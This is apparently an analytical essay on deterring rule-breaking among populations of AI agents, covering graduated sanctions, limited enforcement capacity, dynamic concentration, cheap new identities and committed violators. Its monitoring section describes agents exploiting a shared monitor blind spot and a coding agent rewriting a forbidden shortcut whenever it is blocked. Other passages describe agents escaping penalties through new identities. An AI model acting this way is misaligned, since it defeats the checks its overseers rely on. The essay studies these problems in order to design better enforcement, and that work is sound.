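A light first penalty can still deter an agent that doesn't remember it if the system shows the agent its current standing and the penalty for another violation before it acts. Johnson's protocol would let agents and their operators look up this information and hold them responsible for checking, but the information can't influence an agent that never checks. Putting it directly in the agent's prompt would be more reliable.

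Even then, a small fine may backfire. In tests by Okamoto and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed a plain command more reliably than a rule backed by a weak fine. A first step that repeats the command and describes the later penalties may therefore work better than a small fine. Nobody has directly compared the two as the first step in a series of rising penalties for LLM agents.

Disapproval from other agents is another possible first step. Language models learn from human text and might respond to disapproval, but *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that its effect on their later conduct is unknown. The effect may also differ between a long-running agent that coordinates others and a temporary one created for a single task.

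Training can make up for missing memory too. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) on pricing agents that learned by trial and error. A penalty built into the learning process reduced collusion sharply, and collusion approached zero as the penalty grew. The penalty changed the values that guided the agents' later choices, so they didn't need to recall specific punishments. An LLM agent with fixed weights doesn't learn this way unless its developer retrains it.

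Containment needs neither memory nor learning. Suppose that each violation in the past ten rounds reduces an agent's chance of acting in the next round by 10 percentage points. If the agent violates the norm in a fraction p of the rounds in which it acts, then its long-run share of rounds with an action, s, satisfies

s = 1 − ps, so s = 1/(1 + p).

| Violations per action | Share of rounds in which the agent acts | Violations per round |
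|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 30% | 77% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |

The worst agent does a third less harm without changing its behavior, while the careful agent loses 9% of its activity. Restrictions ease automatically as violations expire, which suits agents that have had a run of bad luck. But this ladder cannot stop persistent violators without a further step, such as suspension or a message to an operator who can repair the agent. When an agent forgets past penalties, the best target for deterrence may be an operator who remembers them.

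### New identities and the top of the ladder

Penalties based on history also require the record to stay with the agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a sanctioned model slightly and redeploy it under a new name, so that its next violation would be treated as a first violation.

The cost of a new identity limits how much the ladder can charge. Suppose again that the nth violation costs n − 1, and that an agent can replace its identity for a cost of c. If it does so after every m violations, its average cost per violation is

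(m − 1)/2 + c/m.

With c = 2, the agent loses least by committing two violations under each identity, for an average loss of 1.5 per violation. Higher steps on the ladder have no effect, because the agent never reaches them. With c = 0.5, the agent discards its identity after every violation and loses only 0.5 each time, so an agent that gains 1 from a violation would have no reason to comply.

Platforms can raise c by making new identities less useful. Under Johnson's protocol, newcomers have little voting weight and cannot review others' work. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model c more broadly, including the business an agent loses when it gives up an established reputation. They find that reputation alone may not discipline an agent that loses little by starting again and can quickly rebuild its reputation.

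A platform can also require a deposit that the agent loses if it violates the norm. This works even if the agent later abandons its identity, but Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits make honest operation more expensive. When mistakes are common, taking the whole deposit after one violation would be the kind of harsh penalty that graduated sanctions are meant to avoid. The platform could instead take a small part for each recorded violation and return the rest when the agent leaves.

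## Limited enforcement capacity and the tipping point between high and low violation

A penalty deters opportunists only if enforcers are likely to impose it. Enforcement capacity is the number of violations that enforcers can check and punish in a given period, and it is often hard to increase quickly. When violations outnumber the cases that enforcers can handle, each violator is less likely to be punished, so more agents gain by violating. Kleiman (2005) called this enforcement swamping in *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime control.

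### Two stable states under the same rules

Suppose that 100 agents each gain 10 by violating a norm, and that the penalty is 40. An enforcer can handle 20 cases per round and picks them at random from the violators. If V agents violate and V is at least 20, each has a 20/V chance of punishment. The expected penalty is

40 × 20/V = 800/V.

Violation pays when this is less than 10, which happens when more than 80 agents violate.

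| Agents violating | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Expected net gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 90 | 22% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 25% | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 33% | 13.3 | −3.3 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | −10 |
| 20 or fewer | 100% | 40 | −30 |

If everyone violates, an agent that switches to compliance gives up 10 to avoid an expected penalty of 8, so nobody switches. If everyone else complies, a lone violator gains 10 but incurs a penalty of 40. The same rules can therefore sustain either state, with a tipping point at 80 violators. Violation spreads above that number, and compliance spreads below it.

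The high-violation state in this example depends on the agents being alike. If their gains ranged evenly from 5 to 15, the 30 agents with gains below 8 would comply even when everyone else violated. Their compliance would make violating riskier for the other 70, and more would stop violating until nobody did. A population of copies of one model, all facing the same temptation, is more likely to stay in the high-violation state.

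### Mistakes use up capacity

Honest mistakes use up enforcement capacity that could otherwise go to deliberate violations. The table shows how many agents must violate deliberately before doing so becomes worthwhile, assuming the other agents make the average number of mistakes for a given error rate.

| Error rate | Mistakes are real violations that also bring the gain of 10 | Mistakes are compliant acts recorded as violations |
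|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 78 | 69 |
| 30% | 71 | 37 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 (violation always pays) |

Faulty records do more damage because they lead enforcers to punish agents that comply. At a 30% error rate, a compliant agent faces 30% of a violator's risk of punishment without the violator's gain. Above an error rate of about 44%, the low-violation state disappears. Improving the records can therefore protect a norm as effectively as adding enforcers.

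### Why more capacity can mean less punishment

While the population stays in the high-violation state, each additional case the enforcer can handle adds one punishment. An enforcer that can handle 24 cases per round punishes 24 agents. With a capacity of 26, the expected penalty is 10.4 even if everyone violates, so violating is no longer worthwhile. Once the agents stop violating, the enforcer has nobody left to punish and can return to a capacity of 20.

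Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer made this argument in a 2009 article, whose abstract appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). They combined game theory with Monte Carlo simulations, which run a model many times with random variation. Raising the probability of punishment could tip a population into its low-violation state and so reduce the amount of punishment inflicted. Concentrating sanctions on some offenders at a time could tip the population with less punishment than random enforcement, especially if warnings came first.

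Kleiman explained the logic with a two-player game in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy). Al and Bob can each comply at a cost of $10 or risk a $15 penalty, and the enforcer can punish only one of them. Al moves first. If Al violates, Bob expects to lose $7.50 by violating too, which is less than the cost of complying. Al foresees this, so both violate and one of them pays the penalty. If the enforcer could punish both, neither would violate.

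An announcement can have the same effect without any extra capacity. If the enforcer says that Al will be the one to pay when both violate, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to pay, so he complies too.

### Punishing in an announced order

Kleiman and Kilmer called the general method dynamic concentration. In the example with 100 agents, the enforcer numbers them 1 to 100 and announces that it will punish the 20 violators with the lowest numbers. Agents 1 to 20 are now certain to receive a penalty of 40 if they violate, whatever the others do, so they comply. The table assumes that the other agents don't think ahead and that they comply only after seeing the enforcer reach their part of the list.

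| Round | Agents complying | Agents violating | Agents punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | None | 1–100 | 20 at random |
| 1 | 1–20 | 21–100 | 21–40 |
| 2 | 1–40 | 41–100 | 41–60 |
| 3 | 1–60 | 61–100 | 61–80 |
| 4 | 1–80 | 81–100 | 81–100 |
| 5 | 1–100 | None | None |

The transition takes 80 punishments, after which there are none. Random enforcement would have led to 20 punishments per round indefinitely. If the enforcer warns each group before its turn and the agents believe it, the transition needs no punishments. The enforcer could also switch to random enforcement after round 2, because with 60 violators even that makes violation unprofitable.

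Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, for taxpayers who can settle their debts or risk having the government seize the money. If the government enforces at random, everyone could settle or everyone could refuse. If it follows a known order and taxpayers reason correctly about each other, the only possible outcome is that everyone settles.

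That reasoning can take many steps. Agent 100 in the example must work out that agents 1 to 20 will comply, that agents 21 to 40 will therefore comply, and so on through five steps. Kapon and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments rarely go beyond two or three. In their preferred design, prioritized iterative enforcement, the government removes taxpayers from the ranking as they pay and keeps telling the rest their current rank. Each taxpayer then only has to see that the remaining enforcement capacity covers them.

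An order can also be based on time. Kapon and colleagues give the example of Operation Ceasefire, a program to reduce gang killings in which police publicly prioritized homicides in the order they occurred. No gang wanted to be the first to kill. A platform for AI agents could likewise punish the first 20 violations in each round, which would work even if agents changed their identities between rounds. But if accidental violations used up the 20 punishments early, any opportunist that noticed could break the rules unpunished until the next round, so the platform would have to keep the count secret.

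### When agents do not respond as the order requires

An order deters only agents that know their place in it. Kleiman compared an order that nobody can work out to a threat that the enforcer never delivers. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* describes police programs that address this by announcing the threat directly to the people it concerns. As with graduated sanctions, a platform can use an agent's prompt to tell it its rank and the penalty. Without this information, agents that don't remember being punished could keep violating, and the enforcer could spend its whole capacity on the same 20 agents every round.

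An enforcer could bluff by telling all 100 agents that punishment is certain. In the example, this would work if just 21 agents believed it and complied, because the remaining 79 would be below the tipping point. Kleiman warned that a failed bluff makes later threats less credible, so the enforcer has to punish more to restore belief in them.

The order also assumes that agents respond to incentives. Suppose that 30 of the 100 agents are committed violators. If they are at the top of the list, they use up all 20 cases every round, and the other 70 agents can violate without risk. If they are at the bottom, the other 70 comply. An enforcer should therefore start with the agents most likely to respond, even though this means leaving the worst offenders until last. Kapon and colleagues ranked taxpayers by a score of this kind,

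(1 − q)D/(qλ),

where q is the probability that a taxpayer can't or won't pay, D is the debt, and λ is the capacity needed to collect it by force.

Frequent mistakes cause a similar problem. At a 30% error rate, punishing mistakes by agents near the top of the list usually uses up the enforcer's capacity before it reaches the end. Only about the first 74 agents face enough risk to comply, and the other 26 violate deliberately. Random enforcement would now do better because, with 26 deliberate violations and about 22 mistakes, every violator would face a 42% chance of punishment and an expected penalty of about 17, enough to make the remaining opportunists comply too. When mistakes are common, enforcing in order is most useful for getting a population below the tipping point, after which the enforcer should go back to choosing cases at random.

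Coordinated violation is harder to prevent. Kleiman acknowledged that commuters could overwhelm the system again if they all agreed to park illegally on the same day, but he thought such explicit agreements were uncommon. AI agents may coordinate more easily. Copies of one model with similar prompts could make the same choice without communicating, and an operator that runs many agents cares only about their total payoff. In the example, the 20 agents at the top of the list would lose 30 each by violating, or 600 in total, while the others would gain 10 each. An operator with more than 80 of the agents would profit from having them all violate. If the enforcer can trace the agents to their operator, it can treat their violations as one case and set a penalty large enough to cover them all.

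### A field test with taxpayers

Kapon and colleagues tested their design in 2021 with Jesús María, a district of Lima that could issue only about 400 orders per month to seize money from taxpayers' bank accounts. They randomly assigned 13,432 taxpayers who were behind on their payments to either the district's usual process or the new one. Under the usual process, most taxpayers received legal notices at about the same time, and the district later seized money mainly from those who owed the most, without telling them their priority.

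Under the new process, the 400 highest-ranked taxpayers received a deadline, six weeks away on average, after which the district would seize the money. When some of them paid, others moved up to take their places. The next 400 heard that seizure would follow within 12 weeks, and the rest learned only that they could move up the list.

Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the taxpayers under the new process, or 7.5% more after a correction for a few very large payments. It made almost the same number of seizures in both groups (533 and 531), so the order made better use of a fixed capacity. The experiment didn't test whether an order can restore compliance in a population where nearly everyone violates, since Jesús María already collected most of its taxes eventually.

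The threats with a short deadline greatly increased payments, while the 12-week threats increased them only slightly. Taxpayers at the bottom of the list became slightly less likely to pay. Telling agents that they have low priority can evidently weaken deterrence until their turn comes.

Delays also complicated the theory, which implies that the enforcer should threaten only as many people as it can punish. Kapon and colleagues give an example with 50 days to collect, taxpayers who take ten days to pay, and capacity for 20 seizures every ten days. Threatening 20 people at a time, all of whom pay, brings in 100 payments. Threatening 50 at a time brings in 150 even if only 60% pay, and the government can still carry out its threat against the 20 in each group who don't. AI agents can respond within seconds, so an enforcer could threaten small groups and move through the list quickly, unless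 the agents' response depends on a human operator changing their instructions.

### Punishing only the lowest contributor

An enforcer can also save capacity by comparing agents' conduct and punishing only the worst. Andreoni and Gee (2012) tested this in *Gun for hire*, using a public goods game with groups of four. Each player had five tokens. A kept token paid its owner $3, and a token in the common pot paid every member $2. Contributing a token therefore cost a player $1 but raised the group's total by $5.

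Only the lowest contributor paid a penalty, or all of the lowest contributors if they tied. The penalty was $3 plus $3 for each token by which that player fell short of the second lowest. This left the lowest contributor $3 worse off than the second lowest, so each player wanted to contribute slightly more than the least generous of the others. If all players reason this way, they end up contributing everything, and nobody pays a penalty.

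Average contributions rose from 1.56 tokens without punishment to 4.57 under this rule. In another treatment, groups could pay for the mechanism, and did so 85% of the time. Andreoni and Gee also compared this treatment with one where players could punish each other directly. Contributions were about the same, at 4.16 and 4.11 tokens, but punishment cost $1.35 per player with the mechanism and $5.86 without it. Players earned $35.44 and $30.69 respectively.

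The rule for ties is essential, and it can require a lot of capacity. Suppose all four players contribute three tokens and the enforcer can punish only one, chosen at random. Each expects to lose 75 cents, less than the $1 cost of contributing another token, so nobody contributes more. *Strategic Enforcement*, a law review article, describes the same outcome when enforcers pursue only the most extreme offenders. Violators reduce their offending to a common level and stay there unpunished. Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019), in *Firing the Right Bullets*, also note that the mechanism relies on punishing ties to avoid a race to the bottom.

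An announced order would solve this problem with one case per group. The first player on the list would be certain to pay a $3 penalty for tying, and would contribute another token to avoid it. The second player would then be first among those still tied, and so on until everyone contributed all five tokens.

When only the worst offender is punished, an agent that contributes nothing by accident takes the penalty for the whole group. An opportunist's best way to exploit this is to contribute one token and hope that another agent errs. In a group of four, this is profitable only if the error rate is above about 36%. If each token still returned $2 to every member, that threshold would fall to about 7% in a group of 20 and 1.3% in a group of 100. Punishing only the worst offender therefore suits small teams of AI agents better than large marketplaces.

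### Why populations stay in their old state

A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. In the example with 100 agents, the enforcer needs a capacity of 26 to end the high-violation state by random enforcement, but once everyone complies, a capacity of 1 is enough to deter a lone violator.

Cutting capacity that far would be unwise because mistakes alone could then push violations past the tipping point, which is 4C violators for a capacity of C cases. If agents err 10% of the time, they make ten mistakes per round on average. With a capacity of 3, the tipping point is 12, and mistakes exceed it in about one round in five. If agents react to the risk they observed in the previous round, one such round could start a return to widespread violation. With a capacity of 5, the tipping point is 20, and mistakes exceed it in fewer than one round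 in 1,000. A designer should therefore keep enough capacity for an unusually bad round.

Hysteresis can also occur when enforcers have unlimited capacity but pay for each punishment themselves. Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, modeled a population where cooperators punish defectors with probability π. Let ξ be the amount that a contributor gets back from each unit it contributes, and ρ the share of defectors. A defector would lose β if everyone punished, and a punisher would pay γ if everyone else defected. Cooperation then does better than defection when

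ξ − 1 + πβ − π(β + γ)ρ > 0.

With π = 1, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, this simplifies to ρ < ξ − 0.2. At ξ = 0.6, cooperation spreads if fewer than 40% of the population defect and collapses if more do. Either outcome is possible when ξ is between 0.2 and 1.2.

When ξ is above 1, contributors get back more than they put in, so cooperation would spread without punishment. But at ξ = 1.1, punishment allows defection to persist if more than 90% of the population defects, because the few cooperators lose so much by punishing. Hintze and Adami confirmed in simulations with 1,024 individuals that the outcome depends on the population's history (hysteresis). Their result suggests that agents that use their own resources for enforcement should suspend it when violators greatly outnumber them and resume once cooperation is more common.

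### How to grade penalties during a wave of violations

Penalties that match the size of the offense are one form of graduated sanction. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) asked whether such penalties still make sense when enforcement capacity is fixed. In their model, two agents each choose no crime, moderate crime or severe crime. The enforcer can investigate only one agent and picks whichever looks worse on noisy evidence. Severe crime always carries the maximum penalty, so the question is whether moderate crime should carry a smaller one.

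Suppose the maximum penalty is 40 and a moderate violation brings half the gain of a severe one. If both agents act alike, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. An agent that commits a moderate violation has a 32% chance if the other commits a severe one and a 68% chance if the other complies.

When both agents commit severe violations that each bring a gain of 24, each nets 24 − 20 = 4. If a moderate violation carries the maximum penalty, an agent that switches to one would net 12 − 0.32 × 40 = −0.8, so neither switches. If the penalty for a moderate violation is only 20, switching nets 12 − 0.32 × 20 = 5.6, so the agents no longer both commit severe violations.

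When both agents comply, the lighter penalty can do harm. If a severe violation would bring 30, a moderate one nets 15 − 0.68 × 40 = −12.2 under the maximum penalty but 15 − 0.68 × 20 = 1.4 under the lighter one, so an agent that would have complied now commits a moderate violation.

Bond and Hagerty prove that reducing the penalty for moderate crime by some amount is always worthwhile during a crime wave, while maximum penalties are often best when crime is low. An enforcer could therefore penalize moderate violations less during a wave, to give violators more reason to improve, and become stricter once most agents comply. But their model assumes that all violations are deliberate. If small violations are mostly mistakes, maximum penalties would do compliant agents a lot of harm even in calm periods. Bond and Hagerty also show that extra enforcement resources can sometimes worsen crime,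 so the benefit that Kleiman and Kilmer found from more capacity isn't guaranteed.

### When AI systems do the monitoring

Cheap AI monitors could remove the cause of congestion. If a system reliably found and punished 30% of violations, however many there were, the expected penalty in the example with 100 agents would always be 12. This would always exceed the gain from violating, so the high-violation state would disappear.

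Partial automation may achieve much less. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a sanction by redesigning its harmful practice, so that the regulator has to detect it again. The firm either complies, does harm until the regulator recognizes the practice, or keeps redesigning. Better monitoring can stop the redesigning, but only if the regulator's investment exceeds a threshold. Below that, more monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. A coding agent that rewrites a forbidden shortcut each time a monitor blocks it would be like the firm in this model.

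Jin and colleagues add that congestion worsens when people have to review what the AI flags. The monitor's false positive rate (the share of compliant acts it flags) then matters as much as its ability to detect violations. The table shows this for 1,000 actions per round, including 50 violations, when people can review only 20 flagged actions, chosen at random. With a gain of 10 from a violation and a penalty of 40, deterrence requires at least a 25% chance of punishment.

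| Violations detected | False positive rate | Actions flagged | Chance that a violation leads to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 140 | 13% |
| 100% | 10% | 145 | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | About 55 | 33% |
| 50% | 1% | About 35 | 29% |

A monitor deters opportunists if it catches half of all violations and rarely flags compliant acts, but not if it catches every violation and also flags 10% of compliant acts.

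The platform could also let the monitor impose penalties without review. With a penalty of 40, a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate, a violator expects to lose 36 and a compliant agent 4. The difference of 32 far exceeds the gain of 10 from a violation, so the platform could cut the penalty to 13. This would still deter violations and would reduce a compliant agent's expected loss to 1.3 per action. When mistakes are common, the main advantage of cheap monitoring may be that it makes light penalties effective.

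These calculations assume that the monitor misses violations at random. If every copy of a monitor has the same blind spot, an agent that discovers the blind spot can exploit it without risk, and running more copies won't help. Monitors may also detect a violation without being able to tell who committed it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies this problem in cyberwarfare and finds that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do, because the defender has more reason to blame the aggressive attacker for any attack and the others run less risk. For AI agents, reliable logs of who did what may therefore be more useful than additional monitors.

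## Agents that never comply and their effect on the others

Committed violators, which break a norm whatever the penalty, can do more harm through their effect on other agents than through their own violations. Opportunists can hide among them, and agents that would otherwise comply may copy them or retaliate, so a population can lose a norm that most of its members would have kept.

### Why cooperation fails among anonymous agents

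Anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if none of them is committed to defecting. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed this with contagion strategies, in which an agent that sees anyone defect starts defecting against everyone. If 1,000 agents meet in random pairs, a single defection spreads to all of them in about 13 rounds, so nobody wants to be the first to defect. Ellison pointed out that one "crazy" player who always defected would ruin this arrangement.

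In the simplest version of the model in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), each of N agents has the same small, independent chance of being a committed violator. The rest are opportunists who care about the future. The agents may know exactly how many others defected in the past, but they don't know whom they are facing, so they can't treat one partner differently from another. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that as N grows, the share of rounds in which opportunists cooperate falls to zero in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

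For example, suppose there are 1,000 agents, each with a 10% chance of being a committed violator, and g = l = 1. Since the agents can't punish individuals, they can only threaten to punish everyone. They might agree to stop cooperating forever if more than 100 agents defect in the first round.

Suppose an opportunist defects in every round, as a committed violator would. It triggers the punishment only if exactly 100 of the other 999 agents are committed violators, which has a probability of 4.2%. It then loses about 0.8 points per round, which is what a cooperator earns when a tenth of its partners defect. There is a 49% chance that fewer than 100 of the others are committed violators, in which case cooperation continues and the opportunist gains about 1 point per round. If more than 100 are, cooperation would have ended anyway. On average, then, each opportunist does better by defecting.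 A much lower limit would deter them, but the committed violators would almost certainly exceed it on their own.

The general proof starts from the fact that an opportunist that always defects earns what a committed violator would earn in a population with one more committed violator. If the number of committed violators is uncertain enough, adding one barely changes the probabilities. An opportunist can therefore earn nearly as much as a committed violator by always defecting, so in equilibrium committed violators can't earn much more than opportunists. But committed violators earn more whenever opportunists cooperate, so opportunists must rarely cooperate.

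Let Δ measure how much one additional defector changes the probabilities. In this example, it equals the probability of the most likely number of committed violators among the other agents, or 4.2%. Let c be the smallest amount by which a defector earns more than a cooperator in the same round, on a scale where payoffs range from 0 to 1. Opportunists then cooperate in at most

(1 + c)Δ/c

of all rounds. With g = l = 1, c is about 1/3, so the limit is about 4Δ.

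| Number of agents | Limit if each has a 1% chance of being a committed violator | Limit at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 2% |

These are upper bounds, so actual cooperation may be lower. The result matters most for large open marketplaces and says little about small teams.

The collective threat fails because agents don't know exactly how many committed violators there are. If everyone knew there were 100, a 101st defector would prove that an opportunist had defected, and the threat could work. A population of copies of one model may be closer to the case where the number is known. If either all the copies are committed violators or none are, a lone defector must be departing from its model's usual behavior. Different prompts, tools and fine-tuning would make the copies less alike and bring back the uncertainty.

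Some committed violators may not know that a norm exists. Sugaya and Wolitzky also apply their argument to a cartel, where a firm that never complies may be unaware that the others are trying to collude. An AI agent that arrives from another platform and was never told about a norm could have the same effect.

If agents can recognize each other, each pair can play grim trigger separately, so committed violators end cooperation only in the pairs they belong to. But in a population of 1,000, two particular agents meet only once every 999 rounds on average. With g = 1, an agent would have to expect to stay for at least 1,000 rounds for the threat of losing one partner's cooperation to deter it. Shared records reduce this problem by letting strangers respond to an agent's past behavior.

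### When rewards fail and fines work

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, studied large populations where agents can identify each other and reward or punish individuals. They found that even then, cooperation requires a way to push a violator's payoff below the population average. If violators always earn more than average, opportunists again prefer to imitate them.

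In this example, ten of 100 agents never contribute to a public good. Each contribution costs the contributor 1 and gives the other 99 agents a total benefit of 3, shared equally. The table compares two ways to encourage contributions.

| Incentive | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 2.73 |
| Contributors pay each other rewards of 2 | 1.70, minus any transaction costs | 2.73 |
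| Non-contributors pay a fine of 2 | 1.70 | 0.73 |

Rewards fail because the contributors have to fund them. A contributor that stops contributing and giving rewards loses the 2 it would have received, but keeps the 2 it would have given and its contribution of 1. Larger rewards don't help, because contributors give as much as they receive. A fine works because the non-contributor can't avoid it by refusing to take part.

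Rewards can work if someone outside the group pays for them. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a wealthy funder that is certain to pay every agent that contributes. A platform operator could play this role, but a large group of funders could not if each of them might be one that never pays.

To make AI agents pay fines they would otherwise refuse, a platform must control something they need. It could hold a deposit, deduct the fine from payments that pass through its system, or restrict access to its tools. A committed violator would ignore an invoice.

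Exclusion has the same effect as a fine only if it takes away the benefits of other agents' cooperation. Suppose helping a partner lowers the helper's payoff by C, raises the partner's by B, and raises every other agent's by X. If everyone refuses to help a violator but continues to help each other, the violator loses B but still gets X whenever others cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that large populations can't sustain cooperation when X exceeds (B − C)/2. With C = 1 and B = 4, the limit is 1.5.

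Refusing to help a violator is an effective punishment when agents help each other fix code, because most of the benefit goes to the agent being helped. An accurate shared knowledge base benefits every reader, including agents that don't contribute, so a ban on contributing would not punish a violator. The platform may have to stop the violator from reading the knowledge base instead.

If violators can be punished individually, patient agents can sustain cooperation even if some agents are committed violators. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof, opportunists identify themselves in the first round by doing something a committed violator never does. This relies on everyone seeing every action correctly. When mistakes are common, a single violation is weak evidence, so agents would need a longer trial period.

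### Cheap new identities

Individual punishment, like graduated sanctions, fails if violators can escape their records by returning as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick analyzed this problem on the internet, where people can easily take a new name, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation in a large population where players have finite lives, can change identities, and occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a drawback of letting players change identities easily, and better strategies can't remove it.

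In a simple version of dues with g = l = 1, established agents defect against newcomers, who must cooperate for one round before they become established. A newcomer gets −1 in that round instead of 1, so an agent that takes a new identity loses 2, which is more than the 1 it gains by cheating an established partner.

If agents live for 100 rounds on average and never make mistakes, about 1% of them are paying dues at any time. But an agent that defects by mistake must start again and pay dues too, because others can't tell it from a cheat. This raises the share of agents paying dues to about 6% at a 5% error rate and 21% at a 20% error rate.

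AI agents make the problem worse because an operator can copy or restart them almost for free. A waiting period deters little, since the operator can create many identities in advance and leave them idle until they are established. Dues must therefore impose a real loss on each identity, such as a deposit or a period of work on poor terms. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's model, also covers paying for identities and committing to keep only one.

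Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability usually fails because online identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose gatherings where each attendee receives exactly one pseudonym. An AI agent can't attend, but its operator could, and the operator could then be held responsible for all of their agents. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the constitution of a simulated town of AI agents instead made agents responsible for the acts of their earlier versions, including under other names, unless the population agreed to release them. Such a rule works only if someone can link an agent to its earlier versions.

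### How one violator can lead others to violate

Opportunists imitate committed violators because they benefit from it. Other agents may violate a norm because they see enough others doing so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in 1978 by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Small differences in thresholds can greatly change how many people join in.

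The table shows four populations of ten agents. Each population has one committed violator, with a threshold of 0. Each of the other agents violates the norm if the number of others it saw violating it in the previous round was at least its threshold. The "one mistake" is an accidental violation by the agent with the highest threshold, or by any one of the agents tied for the highest.

| Thresholds | Final number of violators | After one mistake | After the committed violator is then removed |
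|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, then nine agents at 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0, then nine agents at 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

In the first population, the committed violator leads the agent with a threshold of 1 to violate, which leads the next one to do so, and so on. The second population differs by one agent, whose threshold is 2 instead of 1, so the violation never spreads. But if any of the seven agents with a threshold of 3 or more violates by accident, all ten soon violate. With a 5% error rate, there is a 30% chance of this in each round.

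The last two populations resemble groups of copies of one model, which all react in the same way. Once violation has spread among them, removing the original violator doesn't restore compliance, because each remaining agent still sees eight others violating. When thresholds are spread out, removing the original violator leads the others to comply again, one at a time. A platform with many similar agents therefore has more reason to act before violation spreads.

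According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, when compliance depends on others, people follow a norm if they expect others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think they should (a normative expectation). Seeing a violation weakens the empirical expectation, but seeing it sanctioned can protect the normative one. This may be why Vaid's coding agents copied cheats less often when the shared record marked the cheats as rejected.

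How a platform presents its records also affects what agents see. If 1,000 agents act once per round and 5% violate the norm, a public log of violations gains 50 entries per round and shows none of the 950 compliant acts. Agents that read only this log could conclude that hardly anyone complies. Publishing the compliance rate alongside the violations would help them judge more accurately how often others comply.

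### Making agents resist bad examples

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents could resist imitation without following rules blindly. In one scenario, two pedestrians who were 15 minutes late for a meeting reached a red light just after scripted characters had jaywalked. Ordinary generative agents, which had memory and could reflect and plan, violated the rule 58% of the time when they ran on GPT-4o. The rate was 42% when a traffic officer stood nearby without giving instructions.

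The PAVE agents ran on the same model but assessed the situation in steps. They scored the risk of being caught, the behavior of nearby agents, what others would expect of them, and the benefit of a violation. They also scored the violation's legitimacy, which depended on whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation was as small as possible, and whether a compliant alternative existed. If legitimacy was below an agent's personal threshold, it was prompted to comply regardless of the other scores.

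These agents jaywalked at a rate of 4%, or 2% when the officer was present. When the researchers removed the legitimacy requirement but kept the scores, the rate rose to 39%, so knowing what the norm required was not enough to prevent most of the violations.

The same agents could still break a rule when they had good reason to. During a simulated fire, they crossed against the signal at a rate of 81%, and they began complying again soon after leaving the danger area. Without the legitimacy requirement, they also broke unrelated rules during the fire at a rate of 21% instead of 2%.

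In another version of the fire, officers told agents to hold back. The violation rate was 5% within three tiles of an officer and 65% beyond 12 tiles. The officers' authority had little effect where agents couldn't see them, so a platform that relied on such authority would need enforcers nearly everywhere.

The jaywalking test doesn't show how much of the 58% was imitation, because the pedestrians were also in a hurry. It also involved only two pedestrians in each of five runs. PAVE's legitimacy requirement is an instruction that agents apply to themselves, so it can protect well-meaning agents from bad examples but can't restrain a committed violator. In Granovetter's terms, it raises the thresholds of the agents that use it.

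### How large a committed minority must be

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established convention. In their game, random pairs of LLM agents each chose a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, and populations of 24 agents soon settled on a single name.

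The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. If there were too few of them, the others kept the old convention. When this minority exceeded a critical size, the whole population switched to its name. The critical size varied widely between models, and it was larger when the old convention was a name that the population tended to choose initially. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% of the population for the critical size, and experiments with people that found 25%.

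These results don't apply directly to cooperative norms. In the naming game, nobody gains by being the only one to use a new name, while a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains g. A cooperative norm may therefore be easier to overturn, unless sanctions remove that gain.

A simple model shows how mistakes affect the critical size. Suppose that an agent violates a norm if at least three of its last five partners did, and otherwise tries to comply. Let m be the share of committed violators, ε the error rate of the other agents, and P(x) the probability that at least three of five random partners violated when a share x of the population does so. In a large population, x settles where

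x = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − ε)(1 − P(x)).

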